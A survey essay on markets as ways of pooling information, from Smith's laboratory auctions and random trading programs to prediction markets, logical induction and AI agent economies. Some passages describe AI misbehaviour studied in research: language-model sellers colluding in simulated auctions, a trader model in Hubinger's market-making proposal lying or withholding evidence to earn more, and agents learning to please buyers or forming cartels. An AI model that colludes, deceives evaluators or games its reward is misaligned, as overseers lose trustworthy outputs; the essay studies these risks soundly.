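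In the first period of Smith's test 6A, the price was less than half the predicted one. The volume of trade already matched the prediction, at 12 units, although three of them went to buyers who should have gone without. Repeating the trading periods improved the price far more than the volume.

The markets worked less well when the rules or the incentives were wrong. In test 4A every seller had the same minimum price, $3.10, which was also the predicted price. Selling at that price earned them nothing, so they held out for about 20 cents more. Smith later repeated the design with real money and, it seems, a five-cent payment for each trade was enough to change this. By the third period every trade was at exactly $3.10. In test 8 only sellers could quote prices. Five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80 in the first period, then watched others buy for as little as $2.00. They refused high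 offers from then on, and the average price drifted below the predicted $2.25. It moved back up once buyers could make bids too.

Smith acknowledged that he had kept supply and demand the same for several periods, although they rarely stay constant in real markets. After prices in his most accurate group, a graduate economics class, had settled within a few cents of the predicted price, he gave buyers new cards that raised the predicted price to $3.45. The average price in the next period was $3.68, and two sellers made sales even though their costs should have kept them out. The average in the following period was $3.52. In a pilot experiment, sellers had to decide before the market opened whether to produce, as factories more often do, and they lost their production costs if they found no buyer. Prices approached the prediction more slowly under this rule.

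### The Hayek hypothesis

In *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1982), Smith surveyed the laboratory markets that economists had run by then and found strong support for what he called the *Hayek hypothesis*. Al-Ubaydli and Boettke, in a later paper of the same name, state it as the claim that markets can reach equilibrium prices and achieve the gains from trade even though information is scattered, nobody directs the market, and traders don't treat prices as fixed. Traders in the Arrow–Debreu model do treat prices as fixed, whereas Smith's students named their own.

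A restatement Albrecht co-wrote mentions only the gains from trade. The difference between the two versions turned out to matter, because traders can capture nearly all the gains at prices far from those predicted.

### Programs that bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, Shyam Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that his students found it hard to write a good program and challenged him to enter one of his own. He and Dan Gode wrote a single line of code. Each seller asks for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bids a random price between zero and its value. The program has no memory and no objective to maximise.

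Gode and Sunder put 12 copies of their trading program into a market, six buying and six selling, where the theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. Prices varied more than they did among students but came close to that range, and efficiency was around 99 per cent, about the same as for people. They spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found many bugs, but correcting these did not change the result, which they published in 1993.

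They called the programs *zero-intelligence traders*. They also tested a version that ignored its own value or cost and so could trade at a loss. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their efficiency figures, in per cent, for five markets with different cards.

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
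| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The first row looks better than it should. In the market with eight cards, traders who ignore their cards will probably all end up trading, which yields $120 of the possible $150, or 80 per cent, whoever deals with whom. If the $40 buyer's card were changed to $5 and the $70 seller's to $130, the best possible gain would still be $150, because neither should trade in either case. But if everyone traded, the gain would be only $25, or 17 per cent. The efficiency of careless traders depends mostly on how much damage the wrong trades do.

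### What the rules contribute

Sunder gives most of the credit to the rules of the auction. To see how they work, suppose a seller has one item that costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at $100, and a large crowd value it at $50 each. If the seller picks a buyer at random, the item almost certainly goes to one of the crowd, and half the possible gain is lost.

Now suppose the highest bid wins, and everyone bids a random amount up to their own value. In a large crowd that values the item at $50, somebody will bid very close to $50. The $100 buyer bids more than that half the time, so the average loss falls from $50 to $25. If the crowd values the item at only $10, the $100 buyer loses one time in ten and each loss wastes $90, for an average of $9. If the crowd values it at $90, the $100 buyer loses nine times in ten, but each loss wastes only $10, so the average is again $9. Larger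 mistakes are rarer, although no bidder tries to balance the chance of a mistake against its size. The $50 crowd is the worst case, which matches the minimum expected efficiency of 75 per cent that Sunder gives for these rules.

Letting sellers quote prices too raises this minimum to 81 per cent, but only if traders can keep making new offers. With a single round, a buyer and seller who should trade often fail to do so, and expected efficiency can be as low as 50 per cent. So the random programs rely on repeated attempts within each period, even though they store nothing from one period to the next. Sunder also reports that the results hold in several linked markets, although efficiency falls if traders keep stocks between one market and the next.

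Gjerstad and Shachat object in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the most important restriction, the refusal to trade at a loss, is a piece of good judgement that Gode and Sunder built into the traders, not a rule of the market. An auctioneer can stop a buyer with $200 from bidding $250. But if the buyer values the good at $90, only the buyer can know that a bid of $120 is a mistake.

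This objection seems right. In market 4 the restriction doubled efficiency while the auction rules stayed the same, and Sunder himself says that his traders need "the judgment to avoid losses". It is still surprising that traders can capture nearly all the gains with no skill beyond knowing what one unit is worth to them and turning down deals that would lose them money. The nearest equivalent in a question tree would be a worker who can reliably tell from a small subquestion alone when an answer would do more harm than good. The traders can judge a deal easily because they have a number on a card to compare with the price, but judging an answer may be very hard when the question is vague.

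### When random traders miss the price

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices converge within each period. Buyers with high values tend to bid more and sellers with low costs tend to ask for less, so they usually trade first. The remaining traders have values and costs closer to the predicted price, so the range of possible prices narrows. The range widens again at the start of the next period, because all the traders return to the market and the programs have learned nothing from the last one.

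Gjerstad and Shachat do not accept that the random traders' prices converge. They compare them to prices on a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and a third pays $736, day after day. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for experienced people, and 1.74 for a program that used past offers to estimate which prices others would accept. If they are right, people's prices are steadier because people learn, and the auction rules alone do not produce that steadiness.

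Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, had made a different objection, that even the average price is right only under some conditions. Random trades happen where buyers' range of bids overlaps sellers' range of asking prices. If supply and demand are roughly mirror images of each other, the prices in that overlap centre on the predicted one. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) attributes Gode and Sunder's success with prices to this, since all five of their markets had suitable supply and demand.

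A market without that symmetry might have three buyers who each value the good at $100 and five sellers who each have costs of $50. Two sellers will be left over, so competition should push the price down to $50. Random traders will agree on prices anywhere between $50 and $100, with an average well above $50. Yet all three buyers get a unit and the total gain is $150, the most possible. The market is therefore 100 per cent efficient even though its prices are badly wrong. That error would matter a great deal if people used the prices to decide whether to build another factory.

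*A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites two works that dispute Cliff and Bruten's analysis, a later review of the debate that favours Gode and Sunder and another that finds an error in the critique's mathematics. But the paper's own formula for the first trade in a very large market does not always give the competitive price either. In one example the average is 0.438, while the competitive price is 0.52. Smith's students also had trouble when all the sellers had the same card, at least until he paid them, so this kind of market is a hard test for people too.

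Cliff and Bruten proposed a slightly more capable program. Suppose it is a seller with costs of $50 and is asking for $80. After a trade at $90, it raises its asking price a little. After a trade at $70, if it has not yet sold, it lowers its price part of the way to $70. Programs like this came closer to the human results than random ones did. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, recounts that in 2001 researchers at IBM had people trade against improved versions of this program and another one, and the programs earned about 20 per cent more than the people.

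However, cleverer traders do not always make a better market. In 1990 about 30 programs competed for $10,000 in prizes at the Santa Fe Institute, and the winner was one of the simplest. It waited while others bargained, then took the deal once bids and asking prices were close. This works well while others make offers. In follow-up experiments, where successful programs became more common, the market became less efficient once waiting programs were in the majority. An auction needs somebody to reveal what they would pay, and each trader may do better by leaving that to others.

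### Larger tests and language models

Smith's main result has held up in much bigger samples. Lin and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,000 classroom experiments, a mix of double auctions and bargaining games. In the auctions, prices and quantities were close to the predictions across various countries. Ikica and colleagues (2023) ran 104 double auctions with more than 1,700 people and found that prices converged after a few periods. Prices tended to be too low at first because buyers bargained harder than sellers. Prices had also started too low in Smith's tests 1, 6A and 7.

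Smith expected prices to converge only where traders could not collude and everyone could hear all the bids and offers. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* examined two other possible limits. Prices still converged when traders knew everyone's values and costs, but giving some traders market power consistently moved prices away from the prediction.

Collusion is a concern when traders are language models, because they can talk to each other quickly and at length. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in simulated double auctions. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages, and some models were more prone to collude than others. Random programs cannot collude because they have no means of agreeing on anything. Market designers have to pay more attention to who can talk to whom when traders are more capable.

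### The person who wrote the cards

Smith knew that $2.00 was the right price in his first test because he had written all 22 cards. Anyone who saw them all could have worked out the price as easily as a planner with the full table of tin users. His students found it without seeing all the cards, which is good evidence for Hayek's claim about dispersed facts. But none of them faced a problem whose solution was beyond human understanding, and each trader could check their own success with one subtraction.

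Smith also chose a problem that suits prices. All the units were identical, and nobody needed two different goods together, as people did in Scarf's economy. Nobody could buy to resell either, so a trader could not hoard the good as the tin user did.

Outside the laboratory, an economist can observe that the market for graphite clears, but cannot calculate what share of the possible gains it captures, because nobody knows what every buyer would have paid or what every mine could have produced. Markets where people bet on future events are easier to check, since everyone eventually finds out what happened.

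## Markets that answer questions, 1980 onwards

A *prediction market* sells contracts whose value depends on how a question turns out. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if a new railway opens by June and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance at 70 per cent expects to gain 10 cents on each contract they buy, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent expects to gain 10 cents on each one they sell. The price moves until people want to buy as many contracts as others want to sell. People usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent probability that the railway will open by June.

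This reading is only roughly right. Suppose 60 traders put the chance at 90 per cent, 40 traders put it at 40 per cent, and each has $100. If they all bet everything, the optimists spend $6,000 on "yes" contracts and the pessimists $4,000 on "no" contracts. Each "yes" needs a matching "no", and the pair costs $1, so "yes" must cost 60 cents. But their average belief is 70 per cent. The price would have been 70 cents if everyone had split their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs, like the two traders who bet on the kiln. The same beliefs can therefore produce different prices, depending on how boldly people bet.

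Even so, prediction markets have a good record. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that betting odds predict sports results accurately, and that one market correctly predicted the outcomes of 75 per cent of attempts to replicate earlier scientific studies. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, name elections and the spread of infectious diseases as other promising uses.

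Such a market is harder to use for choosing between options. Suppose a severe epidemic would kill 1,000 people with a health programme and 1,200 without it, and a mild one would kill 100 with it and 120 without. If the government starts the programme only when the epidemic is severe, a market in deaths "if the programme goes ahead" will settle near 1,000, and a market in deaths "if it does not" will settle near 120. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them suggests that the programme kills people. Srinivasan and colleagues warn of this problem, and note that markets designed for making decisions require the decision-maker to choose partly at random, which few governments would accept for a project such as a railway.

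### Who pays for the research

Many small clues may never reach a betting market because they aren't worth the trouble of betting on. Someone who knows that a candidate is unusually popular in one small town can profit only by betting, and first has to judge whether the price already reflects this. A factory owner who knows how to save tin, by contrast, can profit just by saving it.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), by the American economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, turned a similar worry into a general argument. As an invented example, suppose a mining company's shares are worth $100 if there is ore under a certain field and $60 if there isn't. The chances are equal, so the shares trade at $80. A $5,000 survey would show whether the ore is there. If an investor finds ore and starts buying, and everyone immediately realises why, the price jumps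 to $100 before she can make a profit, and she has wasted the $5,000. Investors would therefore stop paying for surveys, but that can't last either, because while the price stays at $80 an investor could make a lot of money by doing one.

Grossman and Stiglitz solve this problem by assuming that some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash to buy a house. Other traders then can't be sure why the price is rising, so an investor who has done the survey can buy some shares before the price reflects the results. Suppose each investor who does the survey trades 1,000 shares. A single investor might gain $15 a share, but with two the gain might fall to $9 a share each, with three to $5 and with four to $3. Three investors will do the survey, because a gain of $5,000 each just covers its cost, and the price will stop about $5 short of the shares' true value. If the survey cost only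 $3,000, a fourth investor would do it too, and the error would shrink to about $3.

Traders recover the cost of their research by profiting from the error that remains in the price, and that profit comes from people who trade for other reasons. A market on an obscure question may have no such people, so whoever wants the answer has to subsidise the market.

### Pooling partial clues

Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder studied markets in which traders get their information free. In experiments published in 1988, people traded a certificate whose value depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, the experimenters had drawn. Each trader learned one state that had not been drawn. If the state was Y, half of them learned "not X" and the other half "not Z". No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together.

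Suppose the certificate pays $1 in X, $3 in Y and $8 in Z, all three are equally likely, and the answer is Y. Traders who know "not X" expect the certificate to pay $5.50 on average, and those who know "not Z" expect $2. If they rely only on their own clues, the first group will buy from the second at up to $5.50, far above the true value of $3. But a careful trader in the first group can work out the answer from an offer to sell at $3.50. If the answer were Z, the others would know "not Y" and value the certificate at $4.50, so they would not sell at that price. They must therefore know "not Z", which means the answer is Y.

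Prices approached the value for the true state when the certificate paid everyone the same, and also when Plott and Sunder replaced it with three certificates that each paid out in only one state. But when a single certificate paid different traders different amounts, the market failed to pool their clues. This is probably because a low offer is then ambiguous, since the seller may have bad news about the state or may just receive a low payout from the certificate.

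The successful markets are the closest laboratory match to the argument from markets, because the price contained an answer that no trader had at the start. Later work suggests that their success is fragile. Brice Corgnet and colleagues repeated the key markets and did not find the same strong evidence that prices reflected everybody's clues. In other experiments, Corgnet, Mark DeSantis and David Porter found that markets pooled information significantly better when all the traders scored highly on tests of careful reasoning and all of them knew this about one another. That fits the example, since an offer of $3.50 is informative only if the seller has thought about the price. Programs that make random offers can capture the gains from trade in a market for goods, but they couldn't infer other traders' clues from an offer.

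### The Challenger disaster

The most famous case outside the laboratory is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that seals in the booster rockets, made by Morton Thiokol, had lost their resilience in the cold. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, examined how investors traded shares in the four main shuttle contractors that day.

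| Company | Role | Change by 12:36 p.m. | Change by 1:00 p.m. | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −6.0% | −7.7% | −11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −8.1% | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −4.8% | −4.8% | −2.1% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −1.8% | −4.3% | −2.5% |

The middle columns start from prices at 11:30 a.m. By the end of the day, Thiokol's loss was more than six standard deviations from its usual daily change, and investors had traded 1.74 million of its shares, compared with about 100,000 on a normal day.

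The prices alone do not support Maloney and Mulherin's suggestion that the market identified the company responsible within minutes. When Thiokol's shares first traded after the news, at 12:36, they had fallen less than Martin Marietta's, so an observer would have suspected Martin Marietta's fuel tank. The evidence that the market singled out Thiokol earlier is that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its shares at 11:52, because too many people wanted to sell, while the other three companies' shares kept trading.

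A blog post, *efficient markets and challenger* (2016), objects that Thiokol's shares may have fallen further because the company depended more on the shuttle. NASA provided 18 per cent of its sales, against 9 to 12 per cent for the others. Maloney and Mulherin had anticipated this and calculated that the difference would explain a fall of only about 4.5 per cent, which seems a good reply. They also point out that Thiokol lost $200 million in market value that day, close to what the disaster eventually cost it. Their total consists of $7 million for the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, and forgone profits of $40 million on repairs and $150 million on a later contract. This match is less convincing because the profit figures assume a margin of 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the total would be about $112 million.

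Nobody has explained how the information reached the market. Some people had it, since a NASA analyst had warned about the seals in July 1985 and Thiokol's engineers had recommended on the morning of the launch that NASA postpone it. But Maloney and Mulherin could not detect how informed traders moved the price, and they found no large trading profits. Much of the adjustment took place while the exchange had halted trading in Thiokol. Stock analysts don't seem to have been the source either, since several called the fall an overreaction in the following weeks.

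It is also a single case with four companies under suspicion, so a random guess would have had a one in four chance of being right, and people retell the story because the market got it right. Even if investors did pool what they knew, the share price identified only the company and not the fault in the booster, so engineers could not have used it to make the repair.

### Betting on mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market for questions that thought alone can settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The researchers, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of safe AI, wanted a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of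 a claim as of anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would already have to be certain that the digit is a 7.

"Logical Induction" (2016) describes a reasoner that gets its probabilities from a market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A theorem prover adds new results each day. The traders are computer programs with limited running time, and they don't need to understand what they trade. If a share in a statement costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 40, a program can buy both for 70 cents and is guaranteed $1, whatever the statement is about.

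A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a program could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each share once the proof arrived. A *logical inductor* is a market that no program with the permitted running time can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists by giving an algorithm for it. On day n, the algorithm takes the first n programs in an endless list and gives each one a limited budget, with less weight for those further down. It scales down any trade that could cost a program more than it has left in some situation that the proofs so far still allow. As proofs arrive, programs that have exploited errors can therefore place larger bets, and programs that have lost money lose influence. The algorithm combines all the trades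 into those of a single trader and searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whatever the truth is. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the combined trader can never make more than $1 in total. If any single program could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no program can.

Such prices exist only if trades change smoothly as prices change. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A program that buys the statement below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. The algorithm therefore admits only programs that taper off their trading as the price nears such a threshold.

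It follows that the price of each statement eventually settles, and the final prices form a consistent set of probabilities. If a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, the market comes to price them near $1 promptly, even if their proofs are too long for the theorem prover to have reached. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

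Traders can profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose a program buys ten shares of one statement at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem prover then proves that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, although nobody knows which ones will pay.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm finds its prices by trying one list after another, and nobody can direct it to a particular question. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and no computer can work out in general how long that is. If one could, people could decide whether any statement is provable by waiting that long and checking whether its price was close enough to $1. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out any general method for deciding this. In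 2016 nobody yet knew whether a small version with simple traders would work well in practice.

The result strongly supports the weak version of the argument from markets. Each program may track only a single pattern, yet together they produce prices that none of them can beat. But the theorem prover never makes a mistake, and the programs have unlimited time to learn from it.

### When a person's opinion settles the bet

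A theorem prover cannot settle a bet on which of two transit systems is better. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed settling such bets by asking a person for their opinion after they have read the arguments. He would train two AI models. One acts as the market maker and predicts how likely the person is to eventually say yes. The other acts as a trader and writes whatever argument will move that prediction furthest. They take turns until the prediction stops moving. The person then reads the arguments and gives an opinion, which the market maker learns to predict.

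Suppose the question is whether design A will cost less than design B, and the market maker starts at 60 per cent. The trader points out that A needs expensive maintenance, and the prediction falls to 30. The trader then adds that the builder has agreed to pay for maintenance, and the prediction rises to 55. If no further argument would change the prediction, and the person also ends up at 55, the market maker learns to start closer to 55 next time. After training, the developers keep only the market maker, which in the ideal case can immediately predict what the person would believe after seeing every argument.

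The feedback is therefore a belief rather than an outcome, and people may find a false argument more convincing than a true one. Hubinger acknowledges this and hopes to reduce the problem by letting the trader question a saved copy of itself from the moment it made an earlier argument. If that argument was a lie, exposing it will change the prediction a lot, so the trader has a reason to expose it, and lying should stop being worthwhile. This works only for lies that questioning or inspection can reveal, not for honest arguments that mislead.

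Hubinger's trader must also optimize only for its next move. If it planned ahead, it could release its evidence in small pieces to earn more, a weakness that Paul Christiano had found in an earlier scheme for paying a liar to tell the truth. Hubinger regards this requirement as an advantage because he thinks developers could more easily check that a model doesn't plan ahead at all than check how far ahead it plans.

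In a comment on the post, a reader raises a different difficulty, the amount a person has to read. Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 numbers and each argument may combine only two of them. In *debate*, a related proposal in which two models argue in front of a human judge, the debaters can keep halving the part of the list they disagree about, reaching a single number after ten steps. In market making, the person has to work out the total from the arguments, which takes 1,023 additions.

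Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the market maker's own totals for the two halves of the list, so that the person only has to add two numbers. If the market maker is right about lists of one number, training should make it right about lists of two, then four, and so on up to 1,024. This is a good answer for addition, but it makes the market much like a question tree, because the person accepts two subanswers without checking them and the total depends on whether they are correct.

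Little evidence so far shows whether the proposal works. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project, showed that openly available language models can play both roles, but it did not implement the training steps. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops market making as a way to coordinate several language models, and presents it as an incentive-based alternative to having a judge decide between them.

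### When the last forecast settles the bet

Srinivasan and colleagues do without both the outcome and the human judge. In their *self-resolving prediction market*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report the market closes with some small fixed probability. The final forecast then stands in for the truth. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives

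r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the forecast before theirs, q is their own, and r is the final one. If someone moves the forecast from 50 to 70 per cent and the market ends at 80, they earn about 0.17. If it ends at 30, they lose about 0.26.

Forecasters may try to influence the final forecast instead of reporting what they believe. They have a reason to exaggerate, because the formula rewards agreement on a confident forecast more than agreement on an uncertain one. The solution is to have enough people with evidence of their own come between a forecaster and the final forecast. Suppose each forecaster has a private clue that is right 80 per cent of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' bound, if the final forecaster has 10 further clues to go on, a false report can be expected to pull the final forecast at most about 10 percentage points away from what the person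 who made the report really believes. With 20 further clues, the limit is only about 1 point. With enough further clues, anyone who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

That condition matters because the market has other equilibria. Everyone could repeat the first forecast whatever their clue, although they would earn nothing. Everyone could also swap "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider these outcomes less plausible, but their theorem does not exclude them.

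It also assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have clues that are independent given the truth. If they have all read the same misleading report, 20 more of them will repeat its mistake, and the market will pay them for doing so. Copies of one person or one language model are likely to have this problem because they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* is sceptical of settling an ordinary prediction market on its own final price. Such a market is a bubble, since a contract is worth only what later traders will say it is worth. The organisers of the replication market did settle some bets this way when the replications took too long, but that market's success is weak evidence for the method, because the traders had expected real results when they placed their bets. Srinivasan and colleagues' design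 avoids part of this criticism, because they prove that honest forecasting can sustain itself under their assumptions. It is unclear whether real forecasters would behave that way. Tests of related schemes have given mixed results, and Srinivasan and colleagues call testing their own scheme the most important next step.

### When the customer settles the bet

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) discuss markets in which AI agents pay one another for their work. The money usually comes from a fixed formula that rewards good results. They suggest replacing the formula with consumers who bid for the results they want, which could bring many people's differing preferences into training.

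Selling information this way has an old problem: a buyer can't tell what a report is worth without reading it, and after reading it no longer needs to pay. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite a solution that works for software but not for people. The buyer sends a language model to read the report and decide on a bid, then deletes everything the model has read, so the model can't bring the report's contents back to the buyer.

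Critics of such markets object that sellers will learn to produce whatever looks good to the buyer. Defenders answer that buyers can also pay other agents to check the sellers' claims, and that if any method of checking works, buyers will use it and sellers will come to expect it. They add that the designer of an artificial market can build in charges for harm to others, which real markets often lack. The argument about checking is reasonable where buyers can tell a good check from a bad one, but they may be no better at judging checks than at judging what the sellers produce.

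The feedback in these markets is the purchase, which records what the buyer thought of the answer at the time. Someone who buys a pencil with a bad lead finds out the first time it crumbles and can go to another maker. A city that buys advice on its transit system may need ten years to find out whether the advice was good, and by then it has paid. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have not yet shown when such markets would reach the best available answer, and they describe precise theoretical results as the most pressing need.

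## Computer programs that pay one another, 1985–2026

Computer scientists have been building economies out of programs since the 1980s. Most chose tasks with a result that someone could check, such as a solved problem or a working piece of code, so they could reward success without having to take an answer on trust. They hoped that payments among the programs would then solve credit assignment by passing the reward back to whichever programs had earned it.

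### The bucket brigade

In 1985 John Holland, an American computer scientist, described a scheme called the *bucket brigade*, after the line of people who pass buckets towards a fire. His programs were simple rules. When certain messages appeared on a shared board, a program had to bid for the right to post its own. In the version that later researchers use, the winner of each auction pays its bid to the program that acted before it, and the last program to act collects the reward.

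Suppose solving a maths problem earns $10 and takes three steps. A planner wins the first auction with a bid of $3, which goes to the market operator because nobody has acted yet. A solver then pays the planner $5 for the right to carry on, and a checker pays the solver $8 and hands in the answer.

| Program | Pays | Receives | Profit if the answer is right | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
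| Planner | $3 | $5 from the solver | $2 | $2 |
| Solver | $5 | $8 from the checker | $3 | $3 |
| Checker | $8 | the reward, if any | $2 | −$8 |

When the answer is wrong, only the checker loses money, even if the solver made the mistake. If the solver is wrong half the time, the checker collects an average of $5 a problem and pays $8, so savings of $30 last about ten problems. If its successor bids only $4, the solver starts to lose $1 on every problem and eventually goes broke too, which makes room for a better solver. The loss reaches the program at fault one step at a time, over many problems. It gets there sooner if the checker can detect bad work and doesn't bid for it.

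A bucket brigade therefore needs programs that persist from one problem to the next. If three new programs with fresh savings handled each problem, each solver would make its $3 no matter how bad its work was.

The scheme is also closer to passing notes than to a question tree. Each program takes over the whole problem in its current state, changes something and sells it on, which Ought would call iteration. No program sends another a subquestion and waits for the reply.

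### Prices for moving cargo

Other researchers used prices to allocate resources, without learning. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler argued in detail for running computer systems as markets, in which programs would buy processor time and storage from one another. In 1993 Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* proposed a more general method, *market-oriented programming*, in which a designer describes a planning problem as an artificial economy and the computer finds the prices that clear its markets.

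In his main example, two shippers must each move 10 units of cargo across a small network, in opposite directions. Each can use a direct route or a detour, and the two detours share one stretch. Congestion makes each stretch more expensive as it carries more cargo. In the simplest version, the shippers split the cost of the shared stretch in proportion to their use. Together they send about 5.7 units along it and pay 16.3 per unit, although one more unit would add about 28 to the total cost. The resulting plan costs 1,143, compared with 1,136 for the cheapest possible plan.

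Wellman then added a carrier for each stretch, a program that sells transport and charges what the last unit costs to move. The price on the common stretch rose to 22.1, traffic there fell to about 4.3 units, and the total cost fell to the minimum. After 72 rounds of bidding, every shipment was within 1 per cent of its best value. In a further version with middlemen, no program handled more than three goods, and the plan was still the best one.

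The programs found the right prices only after the designer noticed that the common stretch was priced too low and put an agent in charge of it. Wellman also relied on the conditions that markets usually need, such as goods that are substitutes and no economies of scale. He acknowledged that an algorithm from 1977 already solved the cargo problem in nearly the same way. He hoped his approach would have the advantage of letting designers add new kinds of agents without redoing the analysis, but he called this speculation. His programs follow fixed bidding rules and don't learn from one problem to the next.

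### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum returned to learning in his 1996 paper *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. In his *Hayek machine*, which he developed further by 1999, one program at a time owns the right to act and collect any reward that follows, until it sells that right to the highest bidder. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh credit Baum with enforcing property rights strictly. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already changed Holland's scheme so that programs set their own bids and money was neither created nor destroyed when they paid one another.

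Baum found that programs able to adjust their bids may produce speculative bubbles. In the maths example, a solver might pay $12 for a problem that can never earn more than $10, because checkers have recently been paying $13, which is the same reasoning that led the tin buyer to fill a warehouse.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this kind of system a *deep market*, because the entire state of the task passes through a chain of owners. They contrast it with a *wide market*, where programs own different goods and work on them at the same time, as loggers and graphite miners do. A deep market avoids the problem of complements, since only one thing is for sale. A wide market would allow far more specialisation, but it would require finding equilibrium prices for many goods at once. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh simply assume an algorithm that can do this.

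### Economy of Minds

In June 2026 Qi and colleagues rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. An agent in *Economy of Minds* consists of two prompts, a bid and some wealth. The model uses one prompt to judge whether the agent should act now, and follows the other when the agent acts. All the agents in an experiment run on the same model, which never changes. Among the agents judged ready to act, the highest bidder wins and pays the previous actor. The last agent to act receives the task's reward.

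The agents also pay rent periodically, so those that never act slowly run out of money. The system deletes bankrupt agents and replaces them either by copying a rich agent with small changes to its prompts, which the paper calls exploitation, or by rewriting a failed agent's prompts to correct its mistakes, which the paper calls exploration. Alchian described much the same process among firms, with imitation, innovation and bankruptcy.

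Each agent keeps one bid for life. When a newcomer first wants to act, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest rival's, which guarantees it a trial. If rivals bid $5 for a step worth $6, a newcomer can enter at $5.10 and make money, and its descendants will bid a little more. An agent that pays $6.50 goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues proved that the surviving bids end up close to what the best agent can earn from the step. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps coming up, that payoffs don't drift, and that the system has some chance of producing a nearly ideal agent whenever bids are too low. The last condition assumes much of what the system is supposed to achieve. The proofs also don't rule out cartels, in which agents overpay one another and can survive as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money.

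Qi and colleagues tested the system in five domains.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (Llama-3.1-8B) | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 65.0% best, 52.5% average | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 20.0% best, 8.5% average | 5.0% best, 1.8% average for self-improving agents |
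| Running neural networks on a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
| Sending data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | $657 best, $673 average | $930 for an evolving coding agent |

On the maths problems, the economy's score rose from 15.9 to 43.9 per cent in the average run, which is worse than one Llama agent working without restrictions. The paper's abstract and introduction, which say that the economy beats stronger single agents, give the best run's score of 57.0 per cent. The average result is still a large gain, because the economy's agents could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time, at most a couple of hundred words. It shows that weak agents can learn to work together, but not that they usually outdo one agent that is free to solve the whole problem.

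On the finance tasks, the economy has the higher average by 7.5 points, but the test had only 20 questions, so the lead is one and a half questions. Each agent in the economy had only one tool, such as web search or a search of company filings, while the single agent had all of them. A single agent with a method for improving itself scored 50 per cent, half a question behind the economy. The scientific test also had 20 questions, and its best score, four right, was the best result from several checkpoints during training.

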